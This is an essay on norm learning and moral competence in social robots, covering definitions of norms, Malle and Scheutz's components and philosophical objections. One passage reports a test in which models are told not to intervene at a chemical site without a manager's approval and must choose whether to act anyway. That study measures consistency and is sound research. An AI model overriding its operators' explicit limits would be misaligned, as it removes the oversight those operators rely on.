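# Moral competence and norm learning in social robots

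## Social robots and the norms they meet

Social robots work among people, who guide much of their conduct by norms that are rarely written down and differ from place to place. A care robot starting work in a residential home can be given a floor plan, a timetable and a list of names, but nobody has a list of the home's norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what a new human member of staff has to learn in the common room of such a home: where to walk without disturbing the residents, when and how one may change the television channel, and how people line up when the snacks arrive. New staff learn these norms by watching others and by making mistakes that people correct or frown at, and the robot has to learn them too.

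In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) define a "social robot" as any robot that collaborates with people, looks after them or helps them. The definition depends on the robot's role, so it includes a mechanical arm that passes tools to a mechanic but excludes a robot with a friendly face that works alone in a warehouse.

In some newer robots, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chooses the words and actions. The robot's software sends the model a camera image and a written description of the task. The model returns a sentence for the robot to speak or the name of an action, such as "hand over the cup", which separate control software turns into movement. The cycle then repeats with a new image. Some models output movement commands directly. A model of this kind has learned some general manners from an enormous amount of text about how people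 behave, but that text doesn't cover local details such as whose chair is the one by the window. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that norms also change too fast, and vary too much between communities, for this kind of prior training to keep up.

### What makes something a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context. The instruction is a norm of a community only if enough of the community's members follow it and demand that of each other. Omissions and mental acts count as actions here. The paper distinguishes at least three types of norm, which prescribe, prohibit or permit an action.

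Condition (i) concerns the norm's prevalence, the share of the community that follows it. In early research, Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes. The share of people who gave each of the top eight answers ranged from 94% down to 21%. These figures measure how many people named a norm, which may differ from how many follow it.

Condition (ii) concerns normative demand, which is how strongly the members insist on a norm. English has terms for different degrees of demand, such as "suggested" and "required", or "frowned upon" and "forbidden", and Malle and colleagues found that speakers largely agree on how to rank them. Demand and prevalence tend to rise together, but not always. People may keep insisting on a declining norm after many have stopped following it. For example, everyone in the home may still say that visitors must sign the book, though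 hardly any visitor does. A norm that benefits whoever follows it may also be nearly universal even though nobody minds the exceptions much.

An agent can do what a norm prescribes without complying with it. For Malle and colleagues, an agent complies only if it knows that both conditions hold and tries to follow the instruction because they hold. A robot that stays a metre behind the person ahead in a queue only because of its collision-avoidance software is therefore not complying with a queuing norm.

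Norms differ from preferences in carrying a normative demand, meaning that people expect each other to follow them. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't require it of each other, so Malle and colleagues class it as a widespread preference. Queuing to order the coffee is a norm because people do expect it of each other. In their other example, a crowd on a hot beach is eating ice cream while other people queue to buy some. Only the queuing is norm-guided, but a robot that simply counted how many people did each thing could hardly distinguish the two. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes agents that would identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. This works well at the beach, where people want ice cream but don't want to wait for it. It would presumably miss norms that people are glad to follow anyway.

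People can follow a habit as regularly as a norm, but they follow a habit whether or not they expect others to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives brushing one's teeth in the morning as an example of a habit. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people prefer to conform to a social norm on condition that they expect others to conform and believe that others think one ought to. These two expectations resemble Malle and colleagues' two conditions, but Bicchieri's are each person's beliefs about everyone else, which can be wrong. In one study that *Social Norms* cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A robot trying to learn the local norm would have got different answers depending on whether it asked those landlords about themselves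 or about other landlords.

Values such as fairness, freedom or dignity apply to a wider range of actions and settings than norms do. "Respect the residents' dignity" expresses a value, but a robot can't do much with it until someone works out what it requires when, for example, the robot enters a bathroom. "Knock before you go in" is a norm because it is an instruction for a specific context.

### Sanctions, and the norm nobody has had to enforce

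A sanction is a response to a violation, ranging from a frown to a punishment. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, describe moral sanctions as social acts that express a judgment, impose a burden on the transgressor and regulate later behavior. Everyday sanctions are mostly mild, such as complaints or criticism, but they can go as far as shaming and exclusion. People can also negotiate and withdraw them more easily than a prison sentence.

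The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield bases her account of norms on sanctions. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she and her colleagues describe a group whose members share a scheme for classifying some behaviour as punishable, and who make the effort to punish it even when they are not the injured party. People then avoid what they can predict others will punish, which produces a stable pattern of conduct. The theory depends on third parties, such as a man who tuts at the robot for blocking the chair of a resident at the next table. If the resident herself snaps at the robot, she may only be retaliating on her own behalf.

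Li, Hadfield and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can observe. The content of the norm can be anything. Hadfield and her co-authors are particularly interested in "silly rules", such as dress codes and greeting rituals, which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare but which groups still enforce seriously. The condition that others can observe the sanctions is harder to apply, because, as Wynn, Hadfield and colleagues note, real sanctions are often no more than silence or avoidance and carry little information about which rule the offender broke.

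The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also distinguishes law from culture. A group's classification is culture if it exists only in what members do and believe, and law if an identifiable body, such as a legislature or a court, announces what is wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast (2010), in *What is Law?*, argue that law can coordinate enforcement only if its classifications are unambiguous. A legislature can also change a law by a vote, but nobody can change the custom about the window chair that way. Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm covers laws as well as customs, provided people obey them and insist on them, so it excludes a statute that everyone ignores.

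The two definitions seem to disagree about norms that nobody has ever needed to enforce. Suppose no one in the home has ever opened another resident's letters, so no one has ever had to object. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, there can still be a norm against opening them. They deliberately leave sanctions out because a community might never have needed them to uphold a given norm. Read literally, Li and colleagues' wording implies that there is no such norm, since there have been no sanctions for anyone to observe.

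The longer essay accepts more kinds of evidence. An observer can infer a group's classification from tempting behaviour that people reliably avoid, as well as from behaviour that they punish, and the essay also mentions asking them. On this reading, the test is the reaction people would expect, so the rule about letters qualifies if the other residents would be indignant at a breach, even though they have never had occasion to be.

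In the remaining case, where nobody would react at all, there is no norm on Hadfield's account. Malle and colleagues could still say there is one if the residents demand the behaviour of each other, but it is hard to see what that demand would consist of without any reaction. One possible reply comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought that people absorb norms so thoroughly that guilt and shame enforce them and outside sanctions become unnecessary. But guilt is a demand people make of themselves, not of each other as condition (ii) requires. So the definitions probably conflict less often than their wording suggests.

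A norm's prevalence is harder to interpret when people evade the norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social norms recounts Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have seen very little sharing, yet their reason for hunting alone makes sense only if a norm of sharing still influenced them. Malle and colleagues' definition can perhaps account for this case, because it ties the instruction to a context, and the hunters avoided the context in which they had to share. But then people can follow a norm by avoiding every situation where it applies, and we learn rather little from a figure for its prevalence.

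The letters are difficult for the home robot whichever definition its designers prefer, because it has no behaviour to watch and no reaction to learn from until it opens an envelope.

### Moral norms and merely social ones

Opening someone's letters seems worse than sitting in their chair, and many people would call the first a moral matter and the second a social one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, moral matters usually involve concerns about other people's welfare and rights, and about justice and fairness. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test based on a similar idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail.

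Turiel and his collaborators told children about a transgression, such as one child pushing another off a swing or a pupil wearing pyjamas to school, and asked whether it was wrong. They then asked whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher said there was no rule against it (authority independence), and whether it would be wrong in another school or at another time (generality). Finally, they asked why. They classified a judgment as moral if the child held that the act was wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities said, and as conventional if the wrongness depended on the authorities and the place.

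In many studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, children judged hitting and stealing wrong regardless of the rules, usually because of the harm, but judged chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name wrong only where a rule forbade it. Most children made this distinction by age four, often sooner. This is strong evidence against earlier theorists' view that young children treat all rules alike. But the experimenters chose transgressions they considered clear cases, so the results provide less evidence about how children judge unclear ones.

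Critics dispute where Turiel drew the line. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that his definition "does not travel well" because people outside the West count many more kinds of offence as moral. The labels are also a problem, because Turiel took authority independence and generality from philosophers who had been trying to define morality but never agreed on any such feature. The children's answers show two patterns, but it takes a further argument to establish that one of them is the pattern of *moral* judgment. Kelly and Stich (2007), with several co-authors, challenged the distinction itself. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, goes further and argues that moral judgment may not be a distinctive kind of judgment at all. In the handbook chapter *Norms* (2025), Andrighetto and Vriens argue more moderately that one can hardly separate social from moral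 norms without first adopting a particular theory.

Failing to knock on the bathroom door, for example, could be bad manners or a violation of someone's privacy, and residents of different backgrounds might answer Turiel's questions about it differently. Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm covers both kinds, so using it doesn't require settling this. Some engineers likewise put all the norms on one list. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives a single set for an assistive robot called ALMI. Still, a robot would need to know what Turiel's questions test, such as whether an authority can change a norm. A manager can tell the robot to stop using residents' titles, but most people would deny that a manager can make it all right to hit residents.

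### Where the research came from

Robot ethics was a small field until the mid-2000s. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle reports a keyword search that found 41 publications on robots and ethics from before 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009 and 170 from 2010 to 2014. Work on moral competence took shape at the end of that period. In 2014 Brown University announced a grant from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research to Tufts University, Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute for a project on giving autonomous robots a sense of right and wrong. Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts, led the project, with Malle, a psychologist at Brown, and Selmer Bringsjord at Rensselaer.

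Malle's group was to study how moral competence works in people. The computer scientists would then try to build the same mechanisms into a robot, and experiments would test whether people trusted the robot's judgments and would leave a relative in its care. Malle and Scheutz published their framework that same year, with a system of norms as the first of its four components. The 2019 paper, also funded by the Navy, concentrated on that component, now called norm competence and defined as the ability to represent, learn, activate and follow a community's norms.

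Hadfield came to the subject from law and economics, where she and Weingast had studied how a group can keep order without a central enforcer. By 2026 she and her colleagues were testing whether language models could infer a community's norms from its members' behavior.

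## What moral competence consists of, and whether a machine can have it

Norm competence is only one part of what Malle and Scheutz think a social robot needs. Suppose the robot in the residential home sees a visitor open a letter addressed to a resident. Even if it knows the norm against this, it still has to notice that the visitor is breaking it, judge how serious the breach is and whether he meant it, decide whether to do anything, and, if it speaks, do so tactfully. Malle and Scheutz call the whole set of abilities moral competence. They list what ordinary people expect of each other, assuming that people will expect at least some of it from social robots too, and don't claim to define "true" moral competence.

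### Five components

In 2014 Malle and Scheutz proposed four components of moral competence, treating norms and the language for discussing them as one. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* they separated these, which gave five components: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Later, in *Learning How to Behave*, they sorted the five into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication). An agent has the constituents and performs the activities, and others learn which norms it has mostly by observing those activities.

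People's system of norms supplies the standard for everything else on the list. People can tell which norms apply from the room, the time of day and who is present, and they adjust when they notice that others' expectations have changed. They also connect specific rules with broader principles and values, so a carer may see knocking on a door as a way to respect residents. A robot would need to do the same in its own workplace. Malle and Scheutz thought in the mid-2010s that this was within reach of AI, especially if designers kept to a manageable set of contexts, such as home care for the elderly. Designers have to build this component first because all three activities rely on norms.

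A moral vocabulary has words for norms and for people's qualities ("fairness", "honesty"), for violations and violators ("wrong", "thief"), and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgiveness"). People use it to teach norms, argue about them and excuse themselves. Malle and Scheutz suggested starting a robot off with a structured set of keywords for sorting text. Language models have made that step largely unnecessary, because they learn these words along with the rest of the language. In the five-part paper, people need the vocabulary even to represent norms, whereas in the later *Learning How to Behave* they use it mainly to communicate. The later view seems more plausible for robots, since a robot could store "knock before entering" as a line of code without having the word "rude".

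Moral cognition depends on a system of norms. It covers noticing that someone has violated a norm and then judging that person. People usually notice violations quickly, but they need more information to assign blame, such as whether the person caused the outcome, whether they intended it, and what they could and should have done instead. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge that she did so intentionally. If they then learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, they conclude it was an accident. A robot would have to begin with the same fairly high suspicion and revise it in either direction. Before that, it would have to divide a stream of events into separate actions and pick out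 the one that broke a norm, which is probably harder from a camera image than from a written sentence.

The "affect" in this component's original name refers to the feelings that accompany moral judgment in people. Malle and Scheutz found the psychological literature unclear on what these feelings contribute, and they don't require a robot to have any, though they think it may have to express some. A robot that calmly says a man deserves considerable blame for hitting a child could upset the people around it, who expect a decent member of the community to sound concerned or outraged.

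Moral decision and action is a separate component because people can have the previous component without it. Young children spot many norm violations while they still struggle to work the same norms into their own plans. A robot that decides well would represent its goals and options, look for relevant information, weigh values and probabilities, and settle on an action while remaining open to new information. Malle and Scheutz think moral decisions differ from other decisions only in that norms guide and constrain the choice. This component therefore depends on the system of norms. It depends less obviously on the ability to judge others, although a robot does something very similar when it foresees that its own action would break a norm.

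Engineers have built a few small parts of moral competence into machines. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, describes EthEl, a program by Susan and Michael Anderson that runs on the Nao robot. EthEl uses principles that an earlier version of the system derived from cases in medical ethics to decide whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a patient who hasn't taken it. Sharkey credits the Andersons with a program that works on an actual robot, but finds its scope disappointingly narrow.

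People use moral communication to regulate each other's behaviour, which Malle and Scheutz consider the most important social function of morality. A robot would need to voice its judgments and explain its own conduct. It would have to distinguish what it did as planned from what went wrong, because people expect reasons for planned actions and causes for mishaps. If the robot woke a resident to give her a tablet, it should explain why the tablet couldn't wait, but if it woke her by dropping a tray, it should explain what made it drop the tray. It would also need to know when to keep quiet. Malle and Scheutz expect people to rank robots below themselves, and criticism from someone of lower rank is often out of place, so the visitor with the letter may not welcome a rebuke from a machine. Communication draws on all the other components: the norms, the words, the judgment of what happened,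 and a record of what the robot had decided to do.

Sharkey points out that Malle's account of these components analyzes what robots would require but has not produced a working robot. Malle and Scheutz would probably agree, since *Learning How to Behave* says that existing robots have rudimentary moral competence at best.

### Why they ask about competence instead of agency

Much of the earlier literature asked whether a robot could be a moral agent. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, for example, DeBaets (2014) requires a physical body, adaptive learning, empathy in action and an orientation toward the good. Other writers have required consciousness, free will or a fear of death. Malle and Scheutz think such criteria raise more conceptual questions than they answer. They also object that the usual definitions of a moral agent mix together the capacity to decide, the mastery of norms, and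 whatever makes it appropriate for others to judge the agent. A robot could have some of these and lack the rest, in which case asking whether it is a moral agent has no useful answer.

Moral competence can be partial. A robot may be able to judge what others do but not make moral decisions itself, or it may do both but be unable to explain its judgments or decisions. At least some of these abilities also come in degrees, as they do in children and in patients with certain clinical deficits. Partial competence suits the way people use robots. A robot that watches a car park at night mostly needs to recognise violations, while one that carries meals needs to act considerately but doesn't need to judge other people's conduct.

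Some accounts of moral agency also allow for degrees. Sharkey describes Peter Asaro's continuum, which runs from amorality to fully autonomous morality, and James Moor's four kinds of ethical agent. Moor starts with machines whose use has ethical effects, such as the robot camel jockeys that replaced child slaves in Qatar, and ends with full ethical agents, which can make ethical judgments and justify them. But a robot could be excellent at spotting violations and very poor at explaining its own, and a list of components can describe that unevenness better than a single scale can. Robots are likely to be uneven in this way for a long time.

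The approach has a weakness, though, because it starts from people's expectations. For each component, Malle and Scheutz ask what would convince people that a robot has it. They predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have a system of norms and at least one of the other four components. But people can be wrong about what a robot has. Sharkey worries that roboticists can increasingly build machines whose looks and behaviour encourage the illusion that they understand people. People who have to rely on a robot need it to be competent as well as seem competent.

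### Competence and performance

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a paper in *Nature* that addresses this problem for language models. Joshua May, a co-author and philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, helps explain its central distinction on the university's news site, the UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

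Two robots might both politely refuse to tell a visitor to the home which tablets the woman in room 12 is taking. The first refuses because its software blocks any sentence containing the name of a drug, and the second because the information is private and the visitor has no claim to it. An observer couldn't tell them apart that day, but only the second is responding to the morally relevant reason. The difference shows the next day, when the first robot also refuses to tell the woman herself what her new tablet is, but tells the visitor, when he asks, whether she still has trouble with her bladder.

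As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge in actual situations. In people, poor performance often hides competence, as when a tired speaker makes mistakes in a language she knows well. With language models the worry is mostly the reverse, that a fluent and sensible answer has no moral understanding behind it.

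Language models invite this worry because their training text includes most of the moral test questions that experts have devised, along with commentary on them, so a good answer may only show that the question was in the training text. Haas and colleagues therefore want evaluators to use new questions, and to vary each question in ways that matter morally and in ways that don't. For example, lying to one's wife becomes acceptable if the lie protects her surprise party, so a competent model's answer should change when that detail is added. Telling the lie on a Tuesday makes no moral difference, so adding that detail should leave the answer the same. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the questions were multiple choice or asked for a brief reply in the model's own words.

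Most existing tests don't measure this. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) finds that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, which is a test of performance. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds that the usual scenarios already highlight their moral features, and that few tests check whether a model notices when it needs more information. Both gaps matter for a robot in the common room, which has to notice for itself that the envelope in the visitor's hand has someone else's name on it.

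Haas and colleagues' distinction applies to every item on Malle and Scheutz's list. A robot could detect violations, choose acceptable actions and offer fitting explanations, all by imitation. But the distinction does not require consciousness or feeling, and May thinks that current AI systems lack moral competence but that future ones might have it.

### Whether moral competence takes feeling

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no machine, or at least no foreseeable one, could have moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* grants that current models lack it if the term is reserved for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others. So the dispute is largely about whether moral competence requires all three.

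Sharkey presents an argument from feeling, part of which comes from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. It goes roughly like this:

1. In humans and other mammals, morality grows out of caring for oneself and one's kin, and this care depends on feelings such as pain, anxiety and the pleasure of company.
2. A being that can't feel these things doesn't care what happens to itself, so it has no concern that it could extend to others.
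3. It can't feel guilt or regret either, so nothing leads it to reflect on what it has done and build a moral framework of its own.
4. Robots have no living bodies and don't feel any of this.
5. Therefore robots cannot develop morality.

Many people find a view like this convincing. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack many mental capacities indispensable to human moral decisions, such as empathy. Bonnie Docherty, whom Sharkey quotes, argues against letting robots decide to kill in battle because a robot "could not truly understand the value of any human life".

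The argument relies on psychology that is still disputed. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that empathy is biased, motivates people rather weakly, and is unnecessary for moral judgment, development or conduct. People often cite psychopaths as evidence that morality needs empathy, but Prinz replies that psychopaths also lack other emotions, such as guilt. His view does little to support the case that robots can be morally competent, because he also thinks that moral judgment and motivation require emotions of some kind, such as anger or disapproval. Malle and Scheutz see no compelling evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, and they cite a study of criminal psychopaths to show that people can make moral judgments with very little emotion. Someone on Prinz's side could answer that psychopaths only repeat what they have heard others call wrong, in which case the question of whether performance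 shows competence applies to people as well as robots.

Even if Prinz is right about humans, step 2 of the argument doesn't follow from step 1. Step 1 describes how mammals came to care for others, and there may be another way to arrive at the same conduct. Malle and Scheutz give a functional reply, asking what a feeling does and whether something else could do the same. If someone feels another person's pain and hurts them anyway, we think something has gone wrong, so the feeling can't be all that matters. It matters because it normally leads people to reduce the pain. If a robot reduced people's pain by carefully considering their situation and emotional state, few would insist that it wasn't acting morally. Caring would then show in what the robot attends to, what it prioritizes and whom it helps.

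Malle also suggests, in Sharkey's summary, that robots need less empathy than people because they have no selfish urges for empathy to restrain. That seems a little optimistic. Even without selfish urges, a robot can have a goal set by its designers, such as delivering forty trays before noon, that conflicts with a slow resident's wish to chat.

Step 3 looks weakest where robots can learn. Guilt makes people reconsider what they did, but a robot could change its behaviour after criticism without feeling guilty, and the residents would notice the change rather than the lack of guilt. Sharkey doubts that robots will ever feel, but doesn't claim to have proved it. She thinks the disagreement about future machines comes down to belief, since there is little tangible evidence that anyone will ever build one that can feel pain.

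### Who answers for what the robot does

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has a different objection, about what it is to face a moral decision. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well that night. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, though they wouldn't object to someone using an app to calculate mortgage repayments.

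Sparrow explains the difference by drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone competent could do the mortgage calculation for you, because who does it makes no difference to the answer. But a moral decision belongs to the person who has to make it. That person can take advice, but any remorse afterwards will be about their own choice. So, Sparrow argues, only a being whose life could be blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness can face a moral decision. Machines don't have such lives. They also lack the expressive faces and bodies by which we tell real remorse from pretence, and he thinks it makes no sense to speak of remorse where nobody could tell the two apart. He concludes that no decision belongs to a machine in the way a moral decision belongs to a person, so machines cannot be ethical or act ethically.

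He also argues that people give weight to moral advice about a hard choice partly because of the life the speaker has led, and that the same sentence can be profound from one person and banal printed on a tea towel. On his view, a machine has no such life and can at most offer ethical information, as a book does.

Sparrow concludes that designers and users do all the ethics and bear the responsibility, though he doesn't deny that machines will act in morally charged situations or that designers can make them behave better or worse. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that most critics who have considered the matter agree that a human being must always bear responsibility for a machine's actions. Sharkey (2017), in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, likewise commends the principle that humans should accept responsibility for what robots do.

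Experiments with simulated scenarios and with an actual robot have found that people readily blame robots that violate norms. For Malle and Scheutz, blame is a way of teaching, since it gives the violator reasons not to do the same thing again. Blaming a robot therefore makes sense as long as the robot can take the blame into account in its next choice. Sparrow would not accept this as responsibility. He complains that writers who think machines can be responsible are using a weakened notion of responsibility, and he has a point, because correcting a machine's behaviour is much less than holding it to account. If the robot gives a resident the wrong tablet, her family will want an answer from the home or the manufacturer, even if the robot never makes the mistake again.

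But Malle and Scheutz don't need to win this argument, because they separated competence from agency so that a robot could have the abilities on their list whether or not anyone may hold it responsible. Sparrow's argument is also about dilemmas, and most of the norms in a care home don't present one. Whether to keep Zack alive may be a question for Adam in particular, but everyone who comes to a bathroom door faces the same question of whether to knock. A robot can get that right without having a life that guilt could ruin.

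### Acting for the right reasons

The last objection has mostly come up in the debate about autonomous weapons, but it applies to a care robot just as well. Imagine a carer who is gentle with the residents only while the inspectors are in the building. She does the right thing during their visit, but for the wrong reason, and most people would give her little moral credit for it. The argument against machines builds on cases like hers:

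1. To act morally, one must do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for a reason, one must take some fact to count in favour of the action.
3. Taking a fact to count in favour of something is an attitude, much like a belief, and machines don't have attitudes.
4. Therefore a machine never acts morally, however well it behaves.

This objection is more threatening than the other two because it rules out what Haas and colleagues require. If step 3 is true, the robot that refused out of respect for privacy could not exist, and every robot is like the one with the word filter. A better record of behaviour wouldn't answer the objection, which applies even if the behaviour is flawless.

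In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer a reply that avoids arguing about attitudes. They discuss the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of a person, which requires two "moral powers", a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good. The sense of justice includes being able to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Because that sounds like an inner state that outsiders could never verify in a machine, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls wanted the condition. He was worried about citizens whose compliance is fragile because they obey the principles while it suits them and would abandon them as soon as the balance of power shifted. On this reading, an agent acts from a principle if it would keep to it across the full range of circumstances, including those where breaking it would benefit the agent.

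The carer shows why this is attractive. We distrust her gentleness mainly because it would stop once the inspectors left. If her kindness survived every change we could think of, it would be hard to say what was still missing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that nobody can demand proof of pure motives from a machine, because people can't give such proof either. Kant thought we can't be certain even of our own. Machines may be easier to examine, since researchers can run the same system through many versions of a situation and see whether it sticks to the principle when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. They may also be able to inspect its internal workings for signs that the principle is guiding its behaviour, though research on how to do this is still at an early stage.

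Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that the mechanism behind a robust commitment could include a separate program that monitors the agent and intercepts actions that break the rules. This may be hard to accept, because the robot in room 12 had something like that and was the example of a robot without competence. The functional answer has to be that the filter failed because it tracked drug names instead of privacy. A filter that got every case right, including cases nobody had foreseen, would have to be sensitive to who is asking, what they already know and what the woman would want. The objection that it is only a filter would then be much weaker. Anyone who still feels that something is missing probably accepts step 3 for reasons that no test of behaviour could address.

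The same reading helps with Malle and colleagues' definition of compliance, under which an agent complies with a norm only if it follows the norm because the community follows and demands it. If the residents agreed that anyone may sit in the chair by the window, a robot that complied in this sense would stop keeping people out of it, whereas one that had merely learned to keep the chair free would continue.

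### How far current models get

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mainly argue that machines could in principle have the moral powers, though they doubt that any current system has them. But they think frontier language models already show considerable normative competence. They say these models can explain the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, pick out the morally relevant features of new cases, and govern their behaviour by long and complex constitutional documents. They also say the models judge more consistently than typical human subjects when the framing varies.

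There is good evidence for part of this. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares model-written guides for analysing moral cases with human-written ones, and finds that the models' guides cover 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. It concludes that earlier studies overstated how badly models reason, partly because their open-ended questions didn't draw out everything the models could say. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do note Kilov and colleagues' finding that raters judged models' moral reasoning to be at human level or better when the important features of a case were plain, but below human level when they were not.

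The claim about consistency is much harder to defend when a model has to act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tests nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a spill. The model must either enter the intervention code or wait. Libert and colleagues wrote each scenario in five different wordings with the same facts, set the stakes at five increasing levels, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model.

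They checked whether a model's choices were consistent, without marking either choice as correct. For example, they tested whether it chose the same way when only the wording changed and whether it avoided switching back and forth as the stakes rose. None of the nine models was consistent across all three jobs. At a single level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. A model's consistency in one job didn't predict its consistency in another.

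The 99-point swing means that the wording determined the model's choice, even though wording is irrelevant to which choice is better. The dilemmas were designed to be difficult, with reasons for both choices, so some inconsistency would be understandable. But a model with no clear preference would make each choice about half the time, whatever the wording. People's answers also change with the wording of a question, and the study has no human baseline to compare the models with.

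This counts against Howells-Whitaker and Lazar by their own test, because they define acting from a norm by how well the behaviour holds up when circumstances change. The two sets of results are compatible if models know a great deal about which considerations matter but use that knowledge unreliably when choosing an action. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* itself cites Rezaei and colleagues' finding that models' competence with moral language doesn't carry over to norms in physical and social settings. For a social robot, failing to use moral knowledge reliably is a bigger problem than lacking the knowledge.

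### Which components the objections reach

None of the three objections rules out a robot having a system of norms. A robot doesn't need feelings or responsibility to learn that people in this home knock on bathroom doors, and even a critic who denies that it acts for reasons can accept that it has stored the norm. The objections don't rule out a moral vocabulary either, since Sparrow accepts that machines can convey ethical information as a book does, and that requires the words.

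Whether a robot can make moral judgments depends partly on whether they require emotions. Even without emotions, the robot can recognise that the visitor has opened someone else's letter. But if Prinz is right that real moral judgment requires emotions, the robot's verdict that the visitor is to blame is only a prediction of what people would say. In a care home, an accurate prediction may be all that anyone wants from the robot.

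The objection from right reasons applies mainly to decision and action. Its success depends on whether responding reliably to the relevant considerations is enough to count as acting on a reason. If it is, researchers can test whether particular robots respond this way, and the results so far are not very good. Responsibility also matters, but it affects who must answer for a decision more than how well the robot makes it.

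Sparrow's argument is strongest against moral communication, though it applies only to some kinds. A robot can explain what caused an accident, and it can give the considerations behind a choice if it has kept an accurate record of them. Criticising someone requires a standing that people may never grant a robot. Apologising is harder still, because an apology normally expresses remorse. Malle and Scheutz say a morally competent robot should apologise and declare that it intends to do better. A resident whose tea the robot has spilled may reasonably doubt that it is sorry, but still want to know that it will carry the next cup more carefully.

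## How a robot can represent a norm

A robot has to store a norm in some form before it can follow the norm or talk about it. A sentence such as "knock before entering" leaves out much of what people know about a norm, including where it applies, how seriously others take it and roughly how many people follow it. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues describe six properties of human norms and derive a requirement for robots from each. Norms come in several types, depend on context, vary in prevalence and carry demands of different strengths. People use these demands to settle conflicts between norms, and they seem to organise the norms for a given context into a set.

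### What the robot has to store

A norm's type determines how it affects the robot's plans. A prescription gives the robot a goal, whose priority depends on how strongly people demand it. A permission confirms a goal that the robot already has. A prohibition makes it drop a goal if pursuing it would involve a forbidden action or outcome. Checking every step of every plan against every norm the robot knows is possible in principle, but would soon take too much computation. Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot should plan mainly from the prescriptions for its present context, which are few and safe to follow, and ask someone if a goal matches none of them. They may overestimate the safety, because a robot that is supposed to serve tea could do so while repeatedly blocking people's view of the television.

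The robot also has to store the context in which each norm applies. Malle and colleagues showed people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a boardroom and a jogging path, and asked what one is supposed to do there. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, report that of the seven most frequently mentioned prescriptions for each of eight scenes, 95% applied to one scene only. The figure for permissions was 84%. Prohibitions were much less specific. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, took the ten most common norms of each type for each scene and found that 87.5% of the prescriptions but only 48.8% of the prohibitions belonged to a single scene.

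Even for prescriptions, 95% is probably too high a figure for a robot's designer to rely on. The scenes were very different from each other. A library and a cave share hardly any activities, whereas the dining room and common room of a care home share many. People also leave out norms they would accept if asked. In a second experiment, participants judged possible actions one at a time for the same scenes. They accepted 95% of the prescriptions that others had named for the scene in front of them, but also 51% of those named for different scenes.

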